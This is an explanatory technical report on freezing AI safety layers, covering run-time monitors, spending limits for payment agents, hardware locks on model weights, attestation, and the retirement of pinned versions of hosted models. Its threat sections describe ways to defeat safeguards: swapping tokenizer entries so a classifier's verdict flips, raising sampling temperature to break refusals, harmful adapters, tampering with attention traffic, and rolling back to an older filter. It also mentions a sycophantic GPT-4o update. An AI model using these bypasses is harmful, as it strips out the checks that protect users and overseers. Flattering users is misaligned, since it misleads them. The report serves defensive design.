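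Sometimes no safe backup exists. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that plan by predicting their surroundings, stresses that run-time assurance needs a backup, not just an alarm. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that checks each recovery manoeuvre before using it. If none passes, the vehicle brakes, but braking is exempt from the check and carries less assurance. Braking is probably the best choice available, though stopping in a fast lane can also cause a collision. The X-62A's safety trips rely on a human pilot for the final recovery, but an unattended device has nobody to take over.

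If the monitor and the controller share a sensor, one fault in it can defeat both. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter can fail at the same time as the planner if both use the same corrupted camera images or map. The heater whose sensor has fallen out has this fault, because its thermostat and cut-off both read 23 degrees from that sensor. A separate sensor of a different type helps, as do physical interlocks like those AECL left out of the Therac-25.

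Finally, a series of individually safe actions can lead to a bad result. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most monitors check for immediate dangers such as collisions. Its own monitor also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its route, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. To do this, a monitor must include in the system's state anything that accumulates, such as fuel used or money spent.

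### Limits that code can check

An AI agent that makes payments can use the same design. A fixed layer of ordinary code receives each proposed payment and applies a few rules (the sums are illustrative):

```
if payee not in approved_list:     refuse
else if amount > 200:              refuse
else if paid_today + amount > 500: refuse
else: paid_today = paid_today + amount
      pay
```

Whatever the language model proposes, it cannot spend more than 500 dollars a day or pay anyone not on the list. This holds if the code handles one payment at a time, nothing else can change the daily total, and only this code has the password to the bank account, just as only the protected compartment on the rover controls the motors. The code limits losses but does not prevent them. An agent could follow both rules and still waste 182,500 dollars a year by buying 500 dollars' worth of useless goods every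 day.

Refusing a payment is an easy backup because the money stays where it is. Other tasks are harder to interrupt or reverse. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records may leave some in each place, so the fixed layer has to be able to undo the whole move, and a message cannot be unsent once it has gone out. The nearest equivalent of a recoverable state is a point where somebody can still reverse the last action. A developer can create more of these points by holding payments for a day or saving messages as drafts.

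How well a rule suits this treatment depends on what the monitor would have to know:

| Rule | What the monitor must know | Can ordinary code decide? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4 mg of a drug in 24 hours | Doses given and their times | Yes |
| At most 500 dollars a day, to approved payees | Amount, payee, daily total | Yes |
| Stay inside a marked area | Position and speed | Yes, within the sensor's error |
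| Run only listed commands | The command and its settings | Yes, if each command has limited effects |
| Do not deceive the user | The truth, and what the user will conclude | No |
| Do not help a criminal | The user's intentions | No |

Even the checkable rules must be chosen carefully. A limit of 4 milligrams may be right for an adult but dangerous for a child, and code that enforces it perfectly cannot distinguish the two cases unless it also receives the patient's weight. A list of permitted commands is useful if it contains narrow commands such as "read this file", but "run this program" can have almost any effect.

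The last two rules pose a different problem because no measurable quantity, such as a vehicle's distance from an obstacle, marks the boundary. The same sentence, "The part is in stock", is honest if the warehouse has one and deceptive if the agent knows that it doesn't. A true statement can also deceive if it leaves out something the listener needs. Similarly, a request to transfer money looks the same whether it pays a supplier or a fraudster.

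A developer who wants to enforce such a rule usually trains another model to judge each case. This can work well on average, but the checker is itself a network that nobody has fully verified, which is the problem run-time assurance was meant to avoid. The proof by Bansal and colleagues requires a check that never approves an unsafe action, and developers can only estimate a learned checker's error rate. If the checker is frozen too, that rate may rise as users and their language change. The checker may also miss the same unsafe actions as the main model, especially if both were trained on similar text, much as a monitor and a controller can share a faulty sensor.

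Refusal is also a weaker backup than stopping a vehicle, because a stationary vehicle is safe on most roads but no single response is safe in every conversation. Refusing to discuss medication protects one user and may leave another, who has just taken too much, without urgent advice.

Developers can still combine the two kinds of check. In the payment system described earlier, the fixed limit caps the loss when the learned filter misses fraud. Harm from the text itself, such as bad advice that a user follows, involves no payment or command for a fixed limit to block, so the learned filter is the only check.

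## How can weights and guardrail code be locked on a device?

A manufacturer can lock weights and guardrail code with anything from a read-only setting on a file to wiring that nobody can alter once the chip has left the factory. Stronger locks prevent more people from making changes, including, at the strongest, the manufacturer. A language model's behaviour also depends on several small files and settings that are easy to leave unlocked.

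### Five locks, from weakest to strongest

The table shows who can still change the software under each lock. A government that can compel the manufacturer can generally make any change the manufacturer could.

| Lock | Owner | Thief with the device | Manufacturer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Yes, with the administrator password | Yes, by removing the storage | Yes, if it has access | Almost none |
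| Signed updates | Only by rewriting the memory directly | Only by rewriting the memory directly | Yes | Keeping a signing key secret |
| Secure boot | Only if the device accepts the owner's key | Only by defeating the check | Yes | A slower start |
| Fuses that hold the software's hash | Only by defeating the check | Only by defeating the check | No | Mistakes are permanent |
| Mask ROM | Only by replacing the chip | Only by replacing the chip | Only by replacing the chip | New masks and chips for each version |

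A read-only file permission makes the operating system stop ordinary programs from changing a file. This prevents accidental changes, but an administrator can remove the permission in seconds. A thief can connect the storage to another computer and edit the file there.

Signed updates rely on a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although only one letter differs. Changing a single weight in the 60.8-gibibyte file of gpt-oss-120b would also produce a completely different 256-bit hash. Some files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do.

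The manufacturer calculates the hash of an update and signs it with a private key. The device holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one, and rejects any update whose signature is wrong. This stops a stranger from installing a forged update, but not a thief from writing directly to the flash memory, because the device checks the signature only when it installs an update.

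*Secure boot* is a start-up check that lets a device run only software signed with an accepted key. A small program in the chip's read-only memory checks the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the AI software. A flaw in the read-only program can defeat the whole chain of checks, and the flaw can't be repaired.

The chain also has to include the weights. A device may check its programs but load the weights unchecked from a separate data file, such as the one the emmtrix generator creates for all but small networks. Hashing a large model would also slow every start, by about 33 seconds for the gpt-oss-120b file at 2 gigabytes per second. A manufacturer can avoid this wait by hashing the file in small blocks and having the device check each block as it reads it.

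Secure boot alone does not prevent updates, because the manufacturer can sign a new version at any time. A government may also want to use that power. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on one iPhone, which accepted only software signed by Apple. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way.

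One-time fuses are tiny links in a chip that a pulse of current changes permanently. Manufacturers use them to store the hash of their public key, so that nobody can substitute another key, and to disable the port through which engineers rewrite the memory during development. Fuses can also prevent *rollback*, the installation of an old version with a known flaw. Suppose version 1 of a filter misses a dangerous prompt and version 2 catches it. Both are validly signed, so a thief could reinstall version 1. If the device burns a fuse when it installs version 2, and its start-up code counts the burnt fuses, it will reject version 1 from then on. But the manufacturer can't return to version 1 either, even if version 2 turns out to be worse.

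Fuses can also prevent the manufacturer from changing the software. If they hold the hash of the software instead of the hash of a public key, and the start-up code checks the software against that hash, the device will run only that version. This takes 256 fuses, but any error in the software stays in every unit. Destroying the private key has a similar effect and costs nothing, but a customer cannot confirm that no copy survives.

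*Mask ROM* is memory whose contents are set by the pattern manufactured into the chip, so nobody can rewrite it. *Two dies in one package* (2021), a teardown of a vintage chip, shows the bits under magnification. Where the insulating oxide is thin, the metal above it is close enough to the silicon to form a transistor, which represents a 1. Elsewhere the oxide is too thick for the metal to have any effect. The factory creates these layers by projecting light through a patterned mask, so changing a bit requires a new mask and a new chip.

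*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) puts the cost of a set of masks at about 2 to 3 million dollars for an older 28-nanometre process. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts it at around 30 million dollars for a 5-nanometre process. Changes are therefore expensive for the manufacturer, but a thief could still remove the chip and solder in another.

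### What a freeze has to cover

Anyone who can rewrite a model's weights can also remove its trained refusals, so the weights are the obvious thing to lock. They are only one of nine components that a freeze must cover:

| Component | What it does | A change that could undo the safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine what the network computes | Retraining removes a refusal |
| Tokenizer | Converts text to numbers and back | Two words swap numbers |
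| Prompt template | Marks who wrote each part of the text | A user's message arrives marked as the developer's |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Someone deletes "do not recommend doses" |
| Sampling settings | Control how the program picks each token | Unlikely answers become more common |
| Adapters | Add small sets of weights to the model | A new adapter changes the answers |
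| Guardrail | Checks inputs, outputs or actions | The score needed to block a message rises from 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Inference code | Runs the network and calls the guardrail | The program ignores the guardrail's verdict |
| Firmware | Starts the device and loads the rest | The device loads a different model |

Changing the tokenizer, a table that matches words to numbers, can defeat a safety classifier even if its weights stay the same. Suppose the classifier labels each message by producing the token for "safe" or the token for "unsafe". If someone swaps those two entries in the table that turns numbers back into text, the output will read "safe" for every message the classifier finds dangerous.

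Sampling settings can be just as important. Suppose a model is about to answer a borderline request. It gives the token "Sorry" a score of 2 and the token "Sure" a score of 0, and every other token is too unlikely to matter. The program divides the scores by the temperature *T* and converts them to probabilities:

```
P("Sure") = 1 / (1 + e^(2/T))
```

The model never begins with "Sure" at temperature zero, where the program always picks the highest score, but it does so 12% of the time at temperature 1 and 27% at temperature 2. A developer who tested only at temperature zero would see no failures, and an owner could then introduce them by changing one number in a settings file.

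*BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports how adapters affected the language model Falcon3-7B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Without an adapter, the model scored 32.52 out of 100 for how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. An adapter that added only 0.22% more weights raised the score to 40.84 without changing any of the original weights. A larger adapter, which added 0.37% more weights in different layers, raised the score only to 33.05. Limiting adapter size would therefore be a poor safeguard, because an adapter's effect also depends on where it attaches. The experiment did not measure refusals, but an adapter that changes how a model answers questions could plausibly change which ones it refuses.

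A manufacturer can lock all nine components together by hashing each one, writing the hashes in a list and then hashing the list. A change to any listed component changes the final hash, which the manufacturer can store in the fuses. If the list omits the system prompt, anyone who can access that file can rewrite it without changing the final hash.

Some data, such as the conversation so far, the user's documents and sensor readings, has to change and so cannot be frozen. The developer therefore has to describe this data in the operational design domain and test the system with a wide range of it.

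### Taalas's HC1

Taalas's HC1, a chip with Llama 3.1 8B built in, shows that a whole language model can fit in mask ROM. Taalas announced the chip in February 2026 and calls it a technology demonstrator. The company lists an area of 815 square millimetres, 53 billion transistors and TSMC's 6-nanometre process. The chip runs in a 2.5-kilowatt server, so it is not yet suitable for small devices.

Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told The Next Platform (2026) that a single transistor can store four bits and carry out the multiplication that uses them. This fixed part sits next to SRAM, a rewritable memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The SRAM holds the model's record of the conversation (the *KV cache*) and any adapters.

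Nobody can alter base weights stored in mask ROM, not even Taalas or a hacker with full control of the server. However, whoever controls the SRAM can still load an adapter, and Bajic writes that users can also adjust how much text the model takes into account. SRAM loses its contents when the power is off, so the server has to reload any adapter after each start. A manufacturer could check the adapter's hash then, or leave out adapter support altogether. The tokenizer, system prompt and guardrail need their own locks unless they are also in ROM. Taalas has kept the architecture "a bit of a black box", in The Next Platform's words, so an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the surrounding software is fixed.

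The model on the chip also differs from the one Meta released, because Taalas stored the weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. Bajic acknowledges that this somewhat reduced its quality. As with any quantised model, a manufacturer would have to test its refusals again. Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the refusals were already about a year and a half old when the HC1 appeared.

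The model in a hardwired chip can't be changed, but the manufacturer can build new chips with a different model. Bajic says that Taalas can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months, and that its first product took 24 people and 30 million dollars. A company running such chips in its own servers could therefore give its customers a different model by replacing the boards. In February 2026, Taalas planned to put a medium-sized reasoning model on its HC1 platform that spring. A much larger model was to follow in winter on its second-generation platform, HC2, which uses standard 4-bit numbers to address the loss of quality. Bajic expects each HC2 chip to hold 20 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need 50 chips.

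These plans now depend on AMD, which completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026. The price was about 2.9 billion dollars, up to 1.4 billion of it conditional (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). When it announced the deal, AMD (2026) said it would develop systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own programmable Instinct graphics chips. Both companies promote hardwired models for their speed and efficiency. Their announcements do not present the fixed weights as a safety feature, so a customer who wants frozen weights cannot assume that future products will have them.

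### Research designs for hardwired models

Three research designs differ in how much of the model they fix, and nobody has yet reported a finished chip for any of them:

| Design | Example model | What stays rewritable | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Adapters, KV cache | Working silicon |
| Immutable Tensor Architecture | Llama 2 7B | Tokenizer, attention, KV cache, sampling | Calculations and small tests on reconfigurable chips |
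| BitROM | Falcon3-1B | Adapters, KV cache | Simulation of a completed 65-nanometre layout |
| Hardwired-Neurons LPU | gpt-oss-120b | Embedding tables, KV cache | Simulation based on a 5-nanometre layout |

The Immutable Tensor Architecture uses a fixed chip to multiply by the weights and an ordinary computer to handle the tokenizer, sampling and *attention*, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. For every token in Llama 2 7B, the chip sends its results to the computer and receives the attention output back once in each of the 32 layers. Someone who controls the computer could alter those numbers in transit and steer the answer without changing the weights. This makes it the weakest of the four designs for freezing a model, even though its weights are as permanent as the others'.

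Building the weights into the circuit also has the least evidence behind it. In a test with 64 multiplications, it reduced the logic needed by a factor of 1.81. But a complete network with just 16,384 weights needed more than three times the capacity of the test chip, while the conventional version used 21%. Li estimates that a chip for a smaller model, TinyLlama 1.1B, would cost 52 to 314 dollars, depending on the number produced and whether the estimate includes the design and masks. Li also expects the design process to set 15% to 25% of the weights to zero because they are very small, but has not yet tested the effect on accuracy.

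BitROM stores weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1, two to a transistor. Zhang and colleagues chose digital circuits because language models are very sensitive to errors in analogue ones. Most of the model's computation happens on the chip, so an attacker has less to intercept than in Li's design. An attacker could still get in through the adapters, which the designers included because they regard a chip that can do only one task as too limited.

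The Hardwired-Neurons design stores a model's weights in the chip's wiring. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so the chip gives each neuron 16 regions, one for each value, and a wire connects each input to the region for its weight. Each region adds its inputs and multiplies the sum once by its value, since 3*a* + 3*b* + 3*c* equals 3(*a* + *b* + *c*). Only the upper layers of wiring differ from one model to another, so the 16 chips that hold gpt-oss-120b can share 60 of their 70 masks.

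Liu and colleagues estimate that the masks for a straightforward hardwired version of the model would cost over $6 billion. With their method, the whole first version would cost $184 million and each later set of weights $44.3 million. They estimate $38 million for the first version of a Llama 3 8B chip, close to the $30 million that Taalas reports spending, though the two figures cover different things. In one budget they assume new weights every year, so each set would stay frozen for about twelve months.

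The embedding tables, which convert each token's number into the list of numbers that the network processes, stay in rewritable memory. Swapping two rows would make the model read one word as another, as would changing the tokenizer. The evaluated design has no adapters, but Liu and colleagues plan to add them, along with programmable sampling. Li suggests keeping 30% to 40% of the weights in rewritable memory so that owners can adapt the model. Hardware designers have good commercial reasons to include such changeable parts, and a manufacturer that wants a frozen safety layer would have to ask for a chip without them.

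ROM also does not keep the weights secret. Li estimates that reading them out of a chip with microscopes would take three to six months and cost more than 50,000 dollars, and warns that measuring the chip's power use might make this cheaper. An attacker who has the weights can use another computer to search for prompts that get past a filter, then use those prompts on every device with the same chip. For a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, attackers mostly don't need to extract the weights, because anyone can download the originals.

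### Checking what a device has loaded

Somebody who relies on a device may want evidence that it is running the approved software. *Attestation* is a signed report from hardware stating which software it has loaded. It works together with the start-up sequence. Before each component runs, the program already running calculates its hash and adds it to a protected register in the chip:

```
register = hash(register, hash(component))
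```

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that loads later cannot erase the record of its own loading. To request a report, an inspector sends the device a random number. The chip signs that number and the register's value with a private key that never leaves the hardware. The inspector checks the signature and compares the reported value with the one expected for the approved software. Because the random number is new each time, a dishonest owner cannot replay an old report.

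The inspector still has to trust some parts without checking them. These parts, called the *root of trust*, are usually the first start-up program, the private key and the circuit that signs with it. A certificate from the chip's manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false reports that an inspector cannot tell from real ones.

Attestation covers only the components that the start-up sequence hashes. If the sequence hashes the weights but not the adapters, a device with a harmful adapter produces the same report as an approved device. If the weights are hardwired into the chip, the chip's certificate could identify them, since no software can alter them, but the sequence would still have to hash the other components. The report describes what the device loaded at start-up, so it may not reflect changes an attacker later makes to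 a program in memory.

The register can also help enforce a freeze. In the payment example, the spending limit works only if no other code has the password to the bank account. The hardware can keep that password encrypted and release it only when the register holds the approved value. If a thief replaces the spending-limit code, the device may still start, but it cannot pay anyone.

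## Can a customer keep a hosted model from changing?

A customer can often keep a hosted model's weights the same for a year or two by requesting a specific version by name. The provider still controls almost everything around the weights and decides when to withdraw that version. A *hosted model* runs on the provider's computers, and the customer's product reaches it over the internet, so the customer cannot use the fuses and read-only memory that can lock a device.

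### What happens to a request

Suppose a clinic's app sends patients' questions to a hosted model through the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets one program make requests of another. Each request contains a question, the clinic's standing instructions, the name of a model and perhaps some settings. The provider's software checks the clinic's account, may screen the text for abuse, and looks up which weights the model name currently stands for. It then picks one of many servers, which applies the prompt template, converts the text to tokens, runs the network and may filter the answer before returning it.

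The clinic controls the text it sends, the model name and any check it runs on the answer. The provider controls most of the other components that a freeze has to cover. In *Your Model Is a Dependency*, Soto Valero (2026) distinguishes direct dependencies, which a customer chooses and can pin, from transitive ones, which come with the direct ones. He concludes that a customer can pin a model's name but not the computation behind it.

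Some of the clinic's own choices also depend on features the provider can withdraw. OpenAI used to let customers store reusable prompts on its servers, but set 30 November 2026 as the feature's end date and told them to move the prompts into their own code. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its API dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts temperature or two related sampling settings. A developer who tested a safety filter at temperature zero cannot use that setting with that version.

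Providers also watch for misuse, and their response can interrupt a service even if the model stays the same. Since November 2026, apps built on Google's cloud have been able to label their requests with an anonymous identifier for each end user. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* explain that this helps Google avoid acting against a customer's whole project when one user breaks the rules.

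### Aliases, pinned versions and retirements

An *alias* is a model name, such as "latest", that the provider may point at a new model. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the model currently used in ChatGPT. In its *Changelog*, OpenAI records an update to the alias on 24 November 2026, promises regular updates and recommends other models for finished products. Google says it pointed gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A product that uses an alias can get a new model without any change to its own code.

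A *pinned version* is a dated name that the provider says will keep referring to the same model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. It lasts until the provider retires it. The three large providers describe retirement differently, and Google has separate terms for its cloud platform and for its Gemini API:

| Service | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for general models and 3 for specialised ones; previews may get only 2 weeks | The standard API rejects them |
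| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
| Google Cloud | Date announced after the next stable version is out | They typically fail |
| Google's Gemini API | Varies by model | They may go to a newer model |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it operates, and partners such as Amazon Bedrock set their own. Google Cloud blocks new users from a model one month before retiring it.

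These promises are less firm than they look. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice even though neither model is named as a preview or specialised variant, and it did not cite the safety exception in its schedule.

Google told customers on 18 September 2026 that it had not deprecated its Gemini 2.5 models and would serve them until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, shows that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 days later, on 2 November. From 1 December, Google sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged the newer model's prices.

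Retirement dates can also move later. In September 2026, Google Cloud postponed the retirement of one image model by more than five months. When OpenAI introduced newer versions of GPT-4 in 2023, it planned to retire the original no earlier than June 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the original model's shutdown date as March 2026. Customers could not have relied on the extra time because the providers had not promised it.

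For a safety layer, it matters a great deal whether requests to a retired model fail or go to a different model. If they fail, the product can detect the error and move to a safe state, as the heater controller does when a reading is out of range. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* described a shut-down model as "completely turned off". Automatic routing now keeps some products running, but the customer gets an untested model under the name they approved. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October Google was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who used the exact name therefore had the model for at most eight weeks.

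### An 18-month approval and ten years of service

Products in regulated industries can take longer to approve than a model version lasts. Suppose the clinic's app needs 18 months for testing and approval and should then serve for ten years. Its developers choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and begin work on 29 September 2025, the date in the version's name. Anthropic's real schedule then gives this timeline:

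```
29 Sep 2025   month 0     work begins on the pinned version
30 Sep 2026   month 12    Anthropic announces its retirement
30 Nov 2026   month 14    requests fail
29 Mar 2027   month 18    approval expected
29 Mar 2037   month 138   planned end of service
```

The version is retired four months before the first patient could use the app. If each version lasts 14 months, covering the whole period would take ten versions and nine replacements. If every replacement needed a full new approval, the app would never reach a patient, because each version would be retired before it was approved.

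Sonnet 4.5 was not unusually short-lived. The next table gives the life of several versions, counted from the date in the name, or from release for Gemini 3.7 Flash:

| Version | Last day | Life | Time left after an 18-month approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 (rerouted) | 8 weeks | None |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | None |
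| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months | None |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months | 7 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 29 months | 11 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 26 March 2026 | 36 months | 18 months |

Even the longest-lived of these versions would have lasted only a year and a half of the planned ten years. The table also overstates how long a customer could use each version, since few teams start work on the day it appears. A customer who plans around the provider's commitments can count on even less time. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, as retiring no sooner than 9 November 2027, a commitment of only 12 months.

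Less regulated products have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the forum thread *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, a customer about to launch an application after a break in the project found that its model would be discontinued in two months. Discontinuation also affects people who use a model through another company's product. Make, a service for automating office tasks, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date.

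To react to a model change, a customer has to know which of its systems call which model. Soto Valero cites a 2026 benchmark of 26 systemically important banks, fewer than half of which had a central, tool-based inventory of their AI systems.

### When hosted behaviour changed

Pinning a model version protects against some changes but not others. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Fortune (2026) reports that the update was criticized as "borderline sycophantic". OpenAI had changed the model inside ChatGPT, where users could not choose a dated version. A product that called a pinned version of GPT-4o through the API would have kept its older weights, but one that called an alias tracking ChatGPT would not have.

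Pinning helped again when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. The blogger Willison noted that the removal came without warning. OpenAI restored the model after paying subscribers complained, then announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It made no change to the API at that time (OpenAI, 2026). API customers who had pinned a version could keep using it, and the current schedule gives them eleven months more than ChatGPT users had.

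A customer who pins a model version can still get bad answers because of server faults. In August and September 2025, three such faults made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent certain requests to servers set up for much longer prompts, and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved a compiler error that affected how the software picked the next token. Anthropic published an account of all three that September. The weights had not changed, and pinning does not hold the compiler or the choice of server constant.

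Providers also retire hosted guardrails. OpenAI offered its text-moderation service, a classifier for harmful text, as a numbered version (007), "stable" and "latest". It shut down all three on 27 October 2025, after six months' notice, so even customers who had pinned the numbered version to keep their filter constant lost it. The replacement was a different classifier, so customers had to measure its errors again.

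Suppose the clinic had set that filter to block any text scoring above 0.5. The new classifier might give 0.4 to a text that the old one scored above 0.5, and the clinic's unchanged rule would then let it through.

### What a replacement costs the customer

Changing the model name in a program takes seconds, but adapting the rest of the product often takes weeks. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of these respondents, 47% said that their company had replaced the model in a working product within the past year while keeping the application around it. Among that group:

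| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| It took more than a month | 36% |
| It took almost no effort | 13% |
| Performance fell and the company reworked the application, or it went back to the old model | 45% |

About a third of all respondents had therefore been through a swap that took weeks. The survey had no question about why companies changed models, and some probably chose to, to save money or get better results. A company that changes by choice can go back to the old model if the new one disappoints, which is impossible once the old model is retired, so the survey may understate how much trouble a forced replacement causes.

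Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the storage company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to the model they begin with. A new model may act differently, which can break a safety check. For example, a program that detects refusals by searching for "I can't help with that" will miss them if the new model words them differently.

PayPal's head of AI product, Ren Zhang, said the company decided to do less fine-tuning partly because the work has to be repeated for each new model. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model on the same date as the model it came from, so fine-tuning does not let a customer keep a model longer.

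The nine replacements in the clinic's timeline would take nine months of engineering at a month each, before counting any repeat of the approval.

### Why providers change and retire models

Providers most often withdraw models because they are short of computers. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and Google gave a similar reason for closing its 2.5 models to new users. Each old model needs servers to hold its weights, however few customers use it. Fortune reports that shortly before OpenAI retired GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, which might be about 100,000 people.

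Keeping an old model available also takes maintenance. The Decoder quotes OpenAI as saying that retiring GPT-4o let it concentrate on the models most people use. In *Deprecation notice*, a message to developers about shutdowns in 2026, the company gave reliability and simpler model selection as its reasons. As old chips wear out, a provider has to move a model to new ones or withdraw it.

Safety can also require a change. Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A customer who had frozen that version would have kept that flaw. If somebody discovers a prompt that reliably defeats a model's refusals, the provider can retrain the model or add a filter for everyone at once, unless it has promised some customers that nothing will change. Exempting a customer from security fixes to the server software is even harder,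 because one unpatched server could expose other customers on the same network.

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model forces users to migrate, deprives researchers of models they were comparing, and creates some safety risks. But a provider that offered everyone a ten-year freeze would have to run a growing collection of old models, each with known weaknesses. Providers therefore have reasons beyond convenience to resist freezing models, and customers who need a freeze will probably have to arrange it separately.

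### Ways to secure a longer freeze

The arrangements below give the customer increasing control over the model. With all but the last, somebody else can still end the freeze:

| Arrangement | What it secures | Who can still end the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Notice, and compensation for a breach | The provider, if it accepts the penalty |
| Dedicated hosting | Servers reserved for one customer | The provider, when the agreement ends |
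| Escrow | A copy of the model after an agreed event | The provider, until that event |
| Open weights on a rented service | The option of moving to another host | The host, on its own service |
| Open weights on the customer's machines | The model and the software around it | Only the customer |

A contract makes changes expensive for the provider but does not physically prevent them. To be useful, it has to cover more than the weights. The clinic would also want it to list the number format, the inference software, the type of chip, the prompt template and the provider's filters. It would also need at least 18 months' notice, to leave time for approving a replacement, whereas Anthropic's standard notice is 60 days.

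Few providers are likely to give up the right to fix a security hole. The clinic could accept that exception if the provider promised to report each fix and let the clinic test it first, though an urgent fix may not leave time for a test.

Compensation is also a poor substitute for a safety function. If the provider withdraws the model and pays the penalty, the clinic still has no working product.

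Dedicated hosting gives one customer its own servers. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to arrange this to keep using a model after its shutdown date. This is the closest option to a long freeze in the three providers' published terms, but OpenAI leaves the details to its sales team and does not promise it to everyone. Reserved servers keep other customers' traffic from altering the model's answers, though changes in the clinic's own traffic could still alter them. The provider still operates the machines, so the clinic has to take the provider's word that nothing on them has changed.

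A customer can reserve capacity without getting dedicated hosting. With Provisioned Throughput, for example, Google Cloud sells a guaranteed rate of tokens per second. This protects the clinic from slow answers when the service is busy, but not from a change of model.

In *escrow*, a third party holds a copy of a product and gives it to the customer if a stated event occurs. Companies have long used it for source code they depend on, usually in case the supplier goes bankrupt. An escrow agreement for a hosted model would have to name retirement as a trigger, since a provider may retire a model even when its business is healthy. The deposit would have to include every component the freeze covers, not just the weights. The clinic would also need suitable chips and people who could run the model, and should test the deposit before relying on it.

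The lifecycle terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer escrow for model weights, and each company has strong reasons to refuse it. The weights are among the company's most valuable property, and it could not recall them after a leak. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term, and hopes to make past models available again at some point. This commitment shows that storage is not the main obstacle, but it gives customers no right to use the stored models.

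Open weights avoid this problem because the customer can download them at the start. Renting a server that already runs them is convenient, but the host can still retire the model. Snowflake, a data company, planned to withdraw both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models from its AI service on 1 May 2026, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. Customers could still get the same weights elsewhere, but another host might use different software or a different number format, so they would have to repeat at least some of their tests.

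If the clinic runs the weights on its own machines, nobody else can retire them. The clinic can hash every file to detect changes and keep the inference software at one version. The file for gpt-oss-120b fits on an ordinary drive. Keeping the model in service for ten years is more a hardware problem. The clinic would have to buy spare chips of the same type at the start, or accept that replacements may round numbers differently and check the model again when it installs them. Its servers also need security patches if they connect to the internet, and a patch may affect the software that runs the model.

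But the clinic could not use the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because their weights are not available to download. It would also lose the provider's monitoring and improved filters, and would need its own staff to respond when somebody found a way around the model's refusals. A large hospital group might manage this, but a single clinic probably could not.

The clinic could instead keep only the safety layer on its own machines and let the hosted model change. A small classifier and some fixed rules would check each answer before a patient saw it, much as a verified monitor supervises an unverified controller in run-time assurance. The clinic would need to keep far less than a whole model, and no provider could retire the clinic's checks. The refusals trained into the hosted model could still change, so the clinic could not count on them. It would also have to test the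 classifier against each new model's answers, because a classifier that catches the old model's mistakes may miss the same mistakes in different words.

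## How can an outsider tell that a model has changed?

A customer can often detect a change in a hosted model by sending the same prompts on two dates and comparing the answers. The owner of a device can hash its weights to check for changes, but a provider's customer never sees the weights. Answers vary even when nothing has changed, because the model picks tokens partly at random and server load affects rounding, so one different answer is weak evidence and the customer needs a statistical test.

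### How the test works

Suppose the clinic finds a question that its hosted model sometimes answers "Yes" and sometimes "No". In January it collects a reference sample by asking the question 20 times, and gets "Yes" 10 times. In June it asks 20 more times and gets "Yes" 17 times. The distance between the samples is the difference between their shares of "Yes" answers, 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35.

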